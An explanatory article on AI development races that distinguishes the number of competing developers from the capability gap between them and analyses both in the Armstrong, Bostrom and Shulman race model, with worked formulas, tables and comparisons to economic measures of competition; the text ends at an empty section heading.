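# Number of competitors and closeness of competition as separate sources of risk in AI races

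## What is the difference between the number of competitors and the closeness of competition?

An AI race is a competition between developers, which may be companies, laboratories or state projects, to be the first to build some very advanced form of AI. The number of developers in a race and the gaps in capability between them can change separately. Writers on AI risk often call both "competition" and then argue that more competition makes developers less careful. It matters which of the two they mean, because a policy that changes one may leave the other unchanged.

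### Why a race puts safety under pressure

A technology race differs from ordinary business rivalry in its prize. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI race*, the first team to succeed gets all or most of the benefits, and in AI these could be large enough to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage. Governments hold a version of this belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and contrasts it with three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake, the race may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of the AI.

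Safety effort can reduce the risk of losing control of AI, but it can also slow developers down, partly because it uses the same resources as other work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that divide their computing power between serving customers, research on more capable models, and research on safety. Its illustrative scenario runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of the computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety, this period lasts 18 months. Near that speed, each percentage point moved away from capability research delays the finish by about 0.11 months, or three days. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent at the expense of capability research would therefore add between two and three weeks. Halving the capability research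 share lengthens the period only to 22.1 months, because a slower developer has more computing power installed by the time it reaches the later stages.

Safety work can also delay a release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that postpones a release to do more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, partly because it was unsure of the model's safety, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT in that time. Some safety work presumably earns back its cost by making products more reliable, and the argument about races concerns only the work that does not.

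Most formal models predict what developers will do under this pressure by looking for a Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices, one for each developer, from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. The developers may all dislike the predicted outcome.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Two equally capable developers race for a prize worth 100, and each either tests its system thoroughly or skips the tests. If both test, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each can expect 50. If only one skips, it wins 80 percent of the time, but an untested winner has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize. The developer that skipped can then expect 64 (80 percent of 80 percent of 100), and its rival 20. If both skip, each can expect 40. Each developer can therefore expect more by skipping, whether its rival tests (64 instead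 of 50) or skips (40 instead of 20). So both skip, and each can expect 10 less than if both had tested.

Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The Axios news article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same outcome among companies, which all invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions barely change.

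The outcome depends on the numbers, though. If an untested system causes a disaster half the time instead of one time in five, a developer that skips testing while its rival tests can expect only 40, less than the 50 it gets when both test, so both testing is now an equilibrium. Both skipping is also an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival skips still does better by skipping (25) than by testing (20). Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

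The risk could instead stay at the original one in five while one developer has a long head start, so that it wins 95 percent of the time if both test and 99 percent if it alone skips testing. Skipping would then bring that developer 79 instead of 95, so it has almost nothing to gain from the shortcut and a good deal to lose. There are still two developers, and only the distance between them has changed.

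### Number, gap and lead

The *number of competitors*, written *n*, is how many developers have a real chance of reaching the goal of the race. A company does not count if it trains language models for its own customers but could not plausibly reach the goal first. Deciding which of today's companies count is a matter of judgement. Gan's baseline has three companies.

A *gap* is the difference in capability between two developers. The *top gap* is the gap between the leading developer and the second, and it determines how much the leader can slow down without being overtaken. The leader's *lead* is the top gap, usually given in months. *Closeness* means how small the gaps are, especially the top gap.

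Formal models, starting with the one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, tend to measure gaps in abstract units of capability instead of months. The conversion into months is not fixed, so a lead can shrink in time while the gap in capability stays the same. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A developer half a scale behind the leader, and following the same path, would be about 15 months behind when the leader reaches the midpoint and about 3 months behind when the leader reaches the end.

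For questions about caution, it still makes sense to measure a lead in months, because caution takes time. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but only about an eighth of a one-year lead. Lifland (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so the United States could not slow down for long enough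 within its lead and would probably need an agreement.

An *entrant* is a developer that is new to the race. *Catch-up* occurs when a developer already in the race reduces its gap to the leader.

### Four invented races

The number of competitors and the closeness of competition are independent in the sense that any value of one can occur with almost any value of the other. The table shows how many months each developer is behind the leader in four made-up races.

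| Race | Months behind the leader | Number (*n*) | Top gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers, level | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 month |
| Two developers, far apart | 0, 10 | 2 | 10 months |
| Five developers, level | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 1 month |
| Five developers, spread out | 0, 10, 13, 16, 19 | 5 | 10 months |

Suppose the race starts with two developers ten months apart. If the laggard catches up to within a month, the top gap falls from ten months to one and *n* stays at two. If instead three entrants arrive 13, 16 and 19 months behind the leader, *n* rises from two to five and the top gap stays at ten months. Using only the word "competition", we would have to say that it increased in both cases, even though only the first shortens the leader's lead.

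Entry can even make a race less close. If two developers are one month apart and a newcomer enters six months ahead of the leader, *n* rises to three and the gap between first and second place widens from one month to six. The effect of a departure depends on which developer leaves. If five developers are spread out, the leader's lead grows when the second-placed developer drops out but doesn't change when the last-placed one does.

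This independence has two limits. A developer that falls far enough behind no longer has a real chance of winning and drops out of *n*, so a very large gap eventually reduces the number of competitors. And if developers are scattered at random over a fixed range of capability, five of them will on average be closer together than two. In a model that places developers this way, number and closeness will rise together even if only one of them affects behaviour.

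The top gap also leaves out how far behind the other developers are. A race with developers at 0, 1, 13, 16 and 19 months has the same *n* and the same top gap as the race of five level developers, but three of its developers are far behind. The two races may feel much alike to the leader, but they are quite different for the developer in third place, which also decides how careful to be.

### Why the two get confused

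The number of competitors and the closeness of competition are confused partly because the same words are used for both. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure on safety in terms of competition in general. They describe a careful firm losing ground to a faster one, which could happen with two firms or with twenty. "Multipolar", a term from international relations for a world with several great powers, suggests that there are several developers and that they are similarly strong. People who ask for a "level playing field" in AI may want lower barriers for newcomers, which would raise the number of competitors, or more equal terms for existing rivals, which would narrow the gaps between them.

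The appearance of a new developer is the most visible event in a race, and it may change the number of competitors, the closeness of competition, or both. A newcomer that releases a model close to the best existing one adds a competitor and makes the competition closer. A newcomer whose model is a year and a half behind only adds to the number of competitors, and by at most one. News reports will probably describe both newcomers as new competitors.

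### The same problem in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they measure competition between ordinary firms. Jan Boone and Jürgen Weigand point out in *Measuring competition* (2000), a working paper for the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, that competition can increase in two ways. Lower entry costs can bring in more firms, or existing firms can compete more aggressively, for instance because the government abolishes a minimum price for bread or lets shops stay open longer. In the second case, efficient supermarkets take customers from small bakeries and corner shops, some of which may close, so the number of firms can fall even though competition has become tougher. Higher entry barriers can also reduce the number of firms, but they make competition softer, so a fall in the number doesn't by itself show whether competition has increased or decreased.

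More refined statistics have the same weakness. The most common is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an index of 2,600. The maximum is 10,000, for a single firm with the whole market. The index rises both when there are fewer firms and when their sizes become more unequal, so it combines number and something like closeness in a single figure. A market split equally between two firms scores 5,000, and a market of five firms with shares of 69, 9, 8, 7 and 7 percent scores 5,004, although the first has two evenly matched firms and the second has a dominant firm with four small followers.

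The index can also stay the same when rivalry intensifies. If two firms with equal shares end a quiet agreement and start a price war, each may keep its half of the customers, which would leave the index at 5,000.

Boone's remedy was to look at profits, because the fiercer the competition, the more a firm with lower costs earns relative to a less efficient one. *A New Way to Measure Competition* (Boone, 2008) derives conditions under which a measure based on firms' profits always moves in the same direction as competition, whether the cause is easier entry or more aggressive behaviour. Boone and Weigand concede that analysts cannot always observe firms' marginal costs well, and that the measure therefore suits comparisons of one industry over time better than comparisons between industries.

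The parallel with AI races is useful but not exact, because Boone and Weigand contrast the number of firms with how aggressively they behave, not with how close they are in ability. Boone's measure in effect takes the gap in efficiency as given and captures how much reward depends on it. Gan's model of an AI race has a counterpart, "contest sensitivity", which sets how strongly a developer's share of the prize depends on arriving earlier than its rivals. A one-day lead is worth the whole prize in a strict winner-take-all race but little if the prize is more divisible, in which case closeness should matter less to how developers behave. Claims about closeness therefore rest on an assumption about the prize, which researchers do not always state.

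### Two questions

Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that the number of competitors and the closeness of competition always have the same effect. In the model, adding developers makes each one race harder, as long as the danger from the industry as a whole, at a given research effort, does not depend on the number of developers. But when all developers publish their findings immediately and work from a common frontier, they slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. This is an extreme case of closeness, in which the gap is zero and no developer can reopen it. It would be rash to apply the result to developers who are a few weeks apart and can still pull ahead.

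One question is whether developers cut corners on safety because they have many rivals or because they have a close one. Another is whether publishing training methods, as distinct from releasing a trained model for download, mainly brings in new entrants or mainly helps developers already in the race catch up. If corner-cutting depends on the gap between the top two developers, a publication that attracts ten newcomers, all far behind, would add little of it, while one that helps only the second-placed developer could add a great deal.

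## What does the first formal model of an AI race say about adding teams?

In the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the teams know about one another, and in one case an extra team can make the race slightly safer. The model first appeared in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a journal version followed in 2016.

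### The rules

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its speed is *c* − *s*, so adding safety slows it down. The fastest team wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team with capability 0.8 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. A weaker rival with capability 0.6 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.4. The rival's AI would then have an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

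A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. A team does not mind who succeeds when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The model draws each team's capability at random from the range 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning safety, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is 10, a weak team can rarely catch a strong one by neglecting safety. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, the one that takes the most risk wins, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any safety precautions.

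Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for a Nash equilibrium in three cases: no team knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's.

### No team knows any capability

If teams know nothing about their own or anyone else's capability, they are all in the same position and choose the same safety level. We can find this level by considering a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

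The team's chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, regardless of the number of teams. Winning gives it *s* on average, and losing to an equally careful rival gives it (1 − *e*)*s*, so turning a loss into a win is worth *es*. The expected gain is therefore ε*es*/μ.

The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, because its AI is then more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. One of *n* evenly placed teams wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

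*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*.

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

In this model, more teams raise the risk because each team has less reason to be cautious. A team with four rivals expects to lose four times out of five, and when it loses, its precautions protect nobody. Gan's model, in which the developers are equally capable, has a related effect. Each developer considers only its own share of the danger it adds, and that share shrinks as more developers join.

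Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability by pointing out that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That description was fair in 2013, but it fits less well once developers can compare their systems on the same tests.

### Every team knows every capability

With full information, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on the capability gap between the top two teams (Δ). The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake it.

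To win, the second team must set its safety level just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is now the leader's safety level. Winning would therefore bring it almost *s* − Δ, while losing brings it (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to lose as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

With *e* = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model for two states and also show that the second team in this case chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*. That is 0.2 in the first example, half the leader's level. The second team's risk-taking puts pressure on the leader but never causes a disaster directly, because the second team never wins.

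To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − *s* over all the gaps that could occur. For *n* teams, the probability density of a gap Δ is *n*(μ − Δ)ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ. If μ is no larger than *e*, the result is

risk = 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

If μ is larger than *e*, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the formula gains the term (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ). When *e* and μ are both 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

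Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this version of the model to study a proposal that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. They treat two teams with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2 as a typical race, neither especially safe nor dangerous. The risk of disaster in that race is 23 percent, and with five teams it would be 45 percent. They explain that the risk rises because the top two teams are more often close together when there are more teams. With full information, this accounts for the whole increase, because the leader's safety level depends only on enmity and the gap between the top two teams.

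### Each team knows only its own capability

In the remaining case, which is the most complicated and contains the exception, each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', so it can judge how likely it is to win. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule *s*(*x*) that every team would follow and under which stronger teams always get higher scores. A team with capability *x* then wins if all its rivals are weaker, which has probability (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

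Lowering safety by ε has the same effect on the team's chances as a small increase in capability. It raises the probability of winning by

ε(*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/((1 − *s*′)μⁿ⁻¹),

where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Each additional win is again worth *es*. The cost is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling the common factors leaves

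*e*(*n* − 1)*s* = (1 − *s*′)*x*.

In the solution, a team's safety level rises linearly with its capability, *s* = *x*/*T*, where *T* = 1 + *e*(*n* − 1). Teams with a capability of *T* or more choose full safety. Stronger teams are more careful because they are likely to win and so have more to lose from a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how weak teams behave. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States, thinking itself weak, rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when it learned the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the model's prediction that a team will race hard if it believes it is weak and can't see its rival's true position. However, a count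 of missiles measures how fast the United States built them, not how much safety it gave up to do so.

The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s*(*x*) over the possible capabilities of the winner:

risk = ∫ (1 − *s*(*x*)) *nx*ⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ d*x*, for *x* from 0 to μ.

If μ is at least *T*, this comes to (*T*/μ)ⁿ/(*n* + 1). If μ is below *T*, it comes to

risk = 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*T*).

The 2013 report prints a different formula for μ below *T*, with μⁿ in place of *n*μ. The printed formula does not follow from the report's own integral. For five teams with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, it gives a risk of minus 78 percent, while the integral gives 44 percent. It also does not match the formula for larger μ at μ = *T*, where the two should be equal.

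The error was probably made in typing up the result, because the paper's discussion is consistent with the integral. According to the discussion, teams at *e* = 1 are safer knowing only their own capabilities than knowing everyone's. For two teams with μ = 1, the printed formula gives a risk of 83 percent under private information, compared with 67 percent under public information. The corrected formula gives 67 percent in both cases, and private information becomes safer once μ exceeds 1. Bova and colleagues, who work from the 2016 article, restate only the formula for public information, which matches the one in the 2013 report. For either version, risks under private information are best calculated from the integral.

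### Two teams against five

The table gives the risk of disaster for two and five teams in three settings, using the corrected formula.

| Setting | Teams | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
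| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

Five teams are riskier than two almost everywhere in the table. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five roughly doubles the risk when all capabilities are known and more than doubles it when teams know only their own. But when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 4, five teams are slightly safer than two.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the exception by noting that only weak teams take risks under private information, and that a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with μ = 4, the chance that the strongest team has a capability below 1.5 is 14 percent if there are two teams and less than 1 percent if there are five.

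But extra rivals also make each team less careful. With *e* = 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.5 is completely safe if it has one rival, but chooses a safety level of only 0.5 if it has four. In the five-team race, any team with a capability below 3 takes some risk. The winner is therefore a team that takes risks 24 percent of the time with five teams, compared with 14 percent with two. The larger race is still safer at μ = 4 because a winner that takes risks tends to be only just below the threshold of 3, where its precautions are nearly complete. Its AI causes a disaster one time in six on average, compared with one time in three in the two-team race.

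The exception is most relevant when enmity is low, meaning that teams don't much mind losing to each other, because it then applies to races that are still dangerous. At *e* = 0.1, five teams become safer than two when μ exceeds about 1.24, where roughly one race in four still ends in disaster. At *e* = 0.5, the crossover comes at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent, and at *e* = 1 it comes at an even lower risk.

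Nothing similar happens when all capabilities are known. High risk then requires only that one rival be close to the leader, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μ as μ grows. Under private information, high risk requires every team to be weak, and its probability falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ, which is much faster when *n* is large.

### The advice to merge

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, so a merger could reduce that too. They see little use in splitting teams up, which would reduce the risk only in the exceptional case, and only if the separated teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities. The abstract of the later article, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), makes the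 practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

The calculations support the advice less directly than they seem to, because they compare races of five and two randomly drawn teams, whereas a merger combines particular teams, which may pool their talent. Going from three teams to two can raise or lower the risk, depending on which teams merge and how capable they are together. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, all of them know this, and *e* = 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, so the risk is 70 percent. If the two weaker teams merge and reach 0.8 together, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If instead the leader absorbs the second team and gains no capability, the gap widens to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent.

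More recent work also gives reason for caution about mergers. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model of AI firms in which industry consolidation and several other policies often have complex, interconnected effects.

### Assumptions

The advice also depends on assumptions about the race itself, including that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this certainty with a probability of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on a parameter *m*, the "decisiveness" of the race. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins 52 percent of the time at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 99 percent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, their model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

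Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck generally makes the race safer. If a small lead guarantees little, states have less reason to give up safety for it, and as *m* approaches 0 they choose full safety. The original model is therefore close to the worst case in this respect. Luck might also weaken the exception for private information, which relies on the strongest team always winning. With luck, each additional weak team would have some chance of winning with a poorly tested AI. This is a conjecture, because Emery-Xu and colleagues only study races between two states.

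Teams in the original model also choose their safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a real race could unfold over time, and suggest that teams could reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. But over time, teams could also make agreements, punish those who break them or become more careful as the danger gets closer, and the model leaves out all of these possibilities.

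Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, argued that teams may need to make their AI safe in some respects for it to work in the real world at all. To the extent that this is true, the model exaggerates the temptation to skimp on safety. The model would still apply to precautions that don't help the AI work.

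The assumption of equal enmity matters more for the number of teams. In reality, a company might not mind losing to one competitor but dread losing to another. The reasoning that gives *s* = Δ/*e* then implies that the leader would have to keep its safety level low enough to deter each rival separately. A second-placed team that is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.2 would not require the leader to lower its safety level, but a third-placed team that is 0.3 behind and has an enmity of 1 would force it down to 0.3. In that race, a merger between the two friendly teams at the top would do little for safety unless it also increased their lead over the hostile one.

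Finally, only the winner can cause a disaster in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. States then choose less safety when neither knows its capability, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With two states, *e* = 1, μ = 1 and no luck, giving the loser the same weight as the winner raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

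*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a simpler game in which two developers each choose to pause or race. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, and catastrophe is likely enough, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. The conclusions probably differ because, in the weighted average, the loser's influence on safety replaces part of the winner's, so each state's own caution has less effect. The loser's AI adds to the danger in the post's game, so a developer that expects to lose still has a reason not to build it.

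If losing teams can also cause disasters, the original model leaves out the most direct way an extra team could add risk. A sixth team with no hope of winning might still build a dangerous AI a few months after the winner, but in the model it can at most change how the other teams behave.

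## In that model, does an extra team add risk by its presence or by narrowing the gap?

An extra team adds risk mostly by narrowing the gap. When every team knows every capability, an extra team affects the risk only if it changes the distance between the top two. When no team knows any capability, the actual gap has no influence, and an extra team adds risk by lowering each team's chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so this division is an interpretation of their equations.

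### When teams can see the gap

With full information, the winner's safety level is the top gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The number of teams does not appear in this rule. Suppose *e* = 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The top gap is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If a third team enters with a capability of 0.3, the risk stays at 60 percent, because the leader still only has to deter the team at 0.5. If it enters at 0.8, the top gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent.

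An entrant can also make the race safer. Two teams with capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 have a top gap of 0.1 and a risk of 90 percent. If a team with a capability of 0.9 joins them, the entrant leads by 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. An entrant lowers the risk only if its lead over the old leader is larger than the old leader's lead over the second team, which here requires a capability above 0.6. In the race between teams at 0.9 and 0.5, the entrant would need more than 1.3, which is impossible if capabilities only go up to 1.

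The effect of an entrant of unknown strength therefore depends on the capabilities of the teams already racing. Suppose the entrant's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it joins teams at 0.5 and 0.4, it lowers the risk 40 percent of the time and raises it 20 percent of the time, and the average risk falls from 90 to 83 percent. If it joins teams at 0.9 and 0.5, it raises the risk half the time and never lowers it, and the average risk rises from 60 to about 72 percent.

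### What a random entrant does on average

Averaged over all possible races, entry raises the risk. If a newcomer joins *n* teams and all capabilities come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. It therefore comes first or second with probability 2/(*n* + 1), which is two thirds when it joins two teams and one third when it joins five. Otherwise, it leaves the gap between the top two teams unchanged.

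The same reasoning appears in the theory of second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, saving the difference between the two. *Heavy Tails Make Happy Buyers* (Bax, 2020) shows how adding a bidder changes that difference, and the result also applies to the gap between the top two teams' capabilities.

When the capabilities of *n* teams are uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, as in the race model, each gap between neighbouring teams averages μ/(*n* + 1), a standard result that Kreider (2026) derives in *A Spacing Estimator*. An entrant that takes second place splits the top gap in two, which halves it on average. An entrant that takes first place can widen or narrow the top gap but makes no difference on average, so all of the average narrowing comes from entrants that take second place.

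Each extra team narrows the gap by less than the one before. With μ = 1, a third team reduces the average gap between the top two teams from 1/3 to 1/4, while a sixth reduces it only from 1/6 to 1/7. If *e* is also 1, the third team raises the risk from 67 to 75 percent and the sixth from 83 to 86 percent.

Individual races vary so much around these averages that the number of teams is a poor guide to how close a particular race is, even though races with more teams tend to be closer in this model. The probability that the top gap is larger than *y* is (1 − *y*/μ)ⁿ. With μ = 1, the gap is below 0.1 in 19 percent of two-team races and 41 percent of five-team races. But if we pick one race of each size at random, the five-team race has the wider top gap 29 percent of the time.

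### The narrowing comes from the assumed distribution

Adding teams does not always narrow the top gap. *Expected difference of order statistics in terms of hazard rate* (Tsirelson, 2019) shows that the average top gap shrinks with each extra draw if the ratio *F*′(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) rises with *x*, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a draw is at most *x*. This ratio measures how likely a draw is to fall very close to *x*, given that it is at least *x*. When the ratio rises with *x*, high capabilities bunch together. Uniform and normal distributions both satisfy this condition.

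In an exponential distribution, the ratio is constant and the average top gap is the same for any number of draws. In a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail and often describes wealth or city sizes, Bax shows that the average top gap grows with each extra draw. More draws give more chances of an outlier far ahead of the rest.

The rule for the winner's safety level doesn't depend on the distribution of capability, so we can use these alternative distributions in the race model. The table shows the results for *e* = 1 and full information. All three distributions have an average capability of 0.5. In the Pareto case, every team has a capability of at least 0.25, and the chance of exceeding a given level above that is inversely proportional to the square of the level.

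| Distribution of capability | Average top gap, 2 teams | Average top gap, 5 teams | Risk, 2 teams | Risk, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 67% | 83% |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 0.50 | 57% | 57% |
| Pareto | 0.33 | 0.51 | 75% | 67% |

The risk is the same for two, five or fifty teams if capabilities are exponentially distributed, and lower for five teams than for two if they follow a Pareto distribution. The two-team Pareto race is riskier than the uniform one, despite the same average gap, because a few very large leads pull up the average and a lead of more than 1 adds no further safety. So the finding that extra teams always add risk under full information holds for the uniform distribution that Armstrong and colleagues chose, but is not a general consequence of having more competitors.

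It is hard to say which distribution best fits AI developers. A long upper tail is plausible if success attracts money and computing power, which then bring more success. But if developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, their capabilities will bunch together and won't be independent draws from any distribution.

### When teams can see nothing

When no team knows any team's capability, an extra team adds risk in the model only by increasing the number of teams. A small safety cut ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, however many teams there are. But extra teams reduce what a team expects to lose by making the cut, because that loss is proportional to the 1/*n* chance it had of winning anyway. The actual gap between the teams doesn't affect the risk, because no team can tell how large it is.

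This result also depends on the uniform distribution. A tiny cut in safety changes the outcome only for a team that would otherwise have come a very close second. Any given team comes second with probability 1/*n*, and the gap between the top two teams is smaller than ε with probability about *n*ε/μ, so the product is about ε/μ. Extra teams make a near-tie at the top more likely but make any given team less likely to be the one in second place, and with uniform capabilities these effects cancel.

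If capabilities are exponentially distributed, near-ties at the top do not become more common as teams join. Both the gain and the loss from cutting safety then shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. If *e* = 1 and the average capability is 0.5, every team chooses a safety level of 0.5 however many rivals it has. A smaller chance of winning therefore isn't enough by itself to make teams less careful, and they must also expect more near-ties at the top.

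### When each team can see only itself

Under private information, extra teams make a strong, careful winner more likely, but they also make each team less careful at any given capability. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the winner's average capability is 0.67, each team's safety level is half its capability, and the risk is 67 percent. With five teams, the winner's average capability rises to 0.83. The risk would fall to 58 percent if each team still set its safety level at half its capability, but each sets it at one fifth, so the risk rises to 83 percent.

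The stronger winner is an effect of number, since the best of five draws tends to be better than the best of two. The loss of caution has more to do with closeness. With private information and *e* = 1, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*n*, which is also its expected lead if it wins. A team with a capability of 0.8 would be 0.4 ahead of a single weaker rival on average, but only 0.16 ahead of the strongest of four weaker rivals, and its safety level would equal that expected lead. With full information and the same enmity, the winner's safety level equals its actual lead.

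This match also explains why private and public information give the same average risk at these values. At lower enmity the match is no longer exact, but teams still become less careful as rivals join.

### The two roles of μ

Changing μ while holding *n* fixed does not isolate the effect of closeness in the model, because μ sets both how much capability matters compared with risk-taking and how spread out the teams are. Bova and colleagues read μ in the first way, as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a measure of the variance of capabilities in one place and of the importance of capability in another.

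Greater spread widens the top gap in many other distributions too. Kochar, Li and Xu (2007), in *Excess wealth order and sample spacings*, proved that if one distribution is more spread out than another in a particular sense, its average top gap is larger for the same number of draws.

To separate the two roles, suppose that each team has a level of skill *q* between 0 and *w*, and that its score is *kq* − *s*. Here *w* is the spread of skill and *k* is how much skill counts in the race. The original model's capability is *kq*, so μ is *kw*, and doubling *k* has the same effect on the risk as doubling *w*. But doubling *k* leaves the teams as close in skill as before and means that cutting corners makes up for less of the difference, while doubling *w* moves the teams further apart in skill.

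Policies could affect *k* and the gap in skill separately. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage, which would raise *k*. Preventing a laggard from copying the leader would preserve that gap without changing *k*.

We can use μ for a rough test because five teams spread over a range of 2 have the same average top gap as two teams spread over a range of 1. The table shows the risk in each case for *e* = 1.

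| | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average top gap | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Risk, no capability known | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Risk, only own capability known | 67% | 83% | 67% |
| Risk, all capabilities known | 67% | 83% | 67% |

Restoring the average gap removes nearly all of the extra risk from the three additional teams when teams know at least their own capability, and two thirds of it when they don't know even that. Because μ has two roles, the last column could also represent five teams that are as close in capability as before, in a race where capability counts for twice as much.

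### Varying number and gap separately

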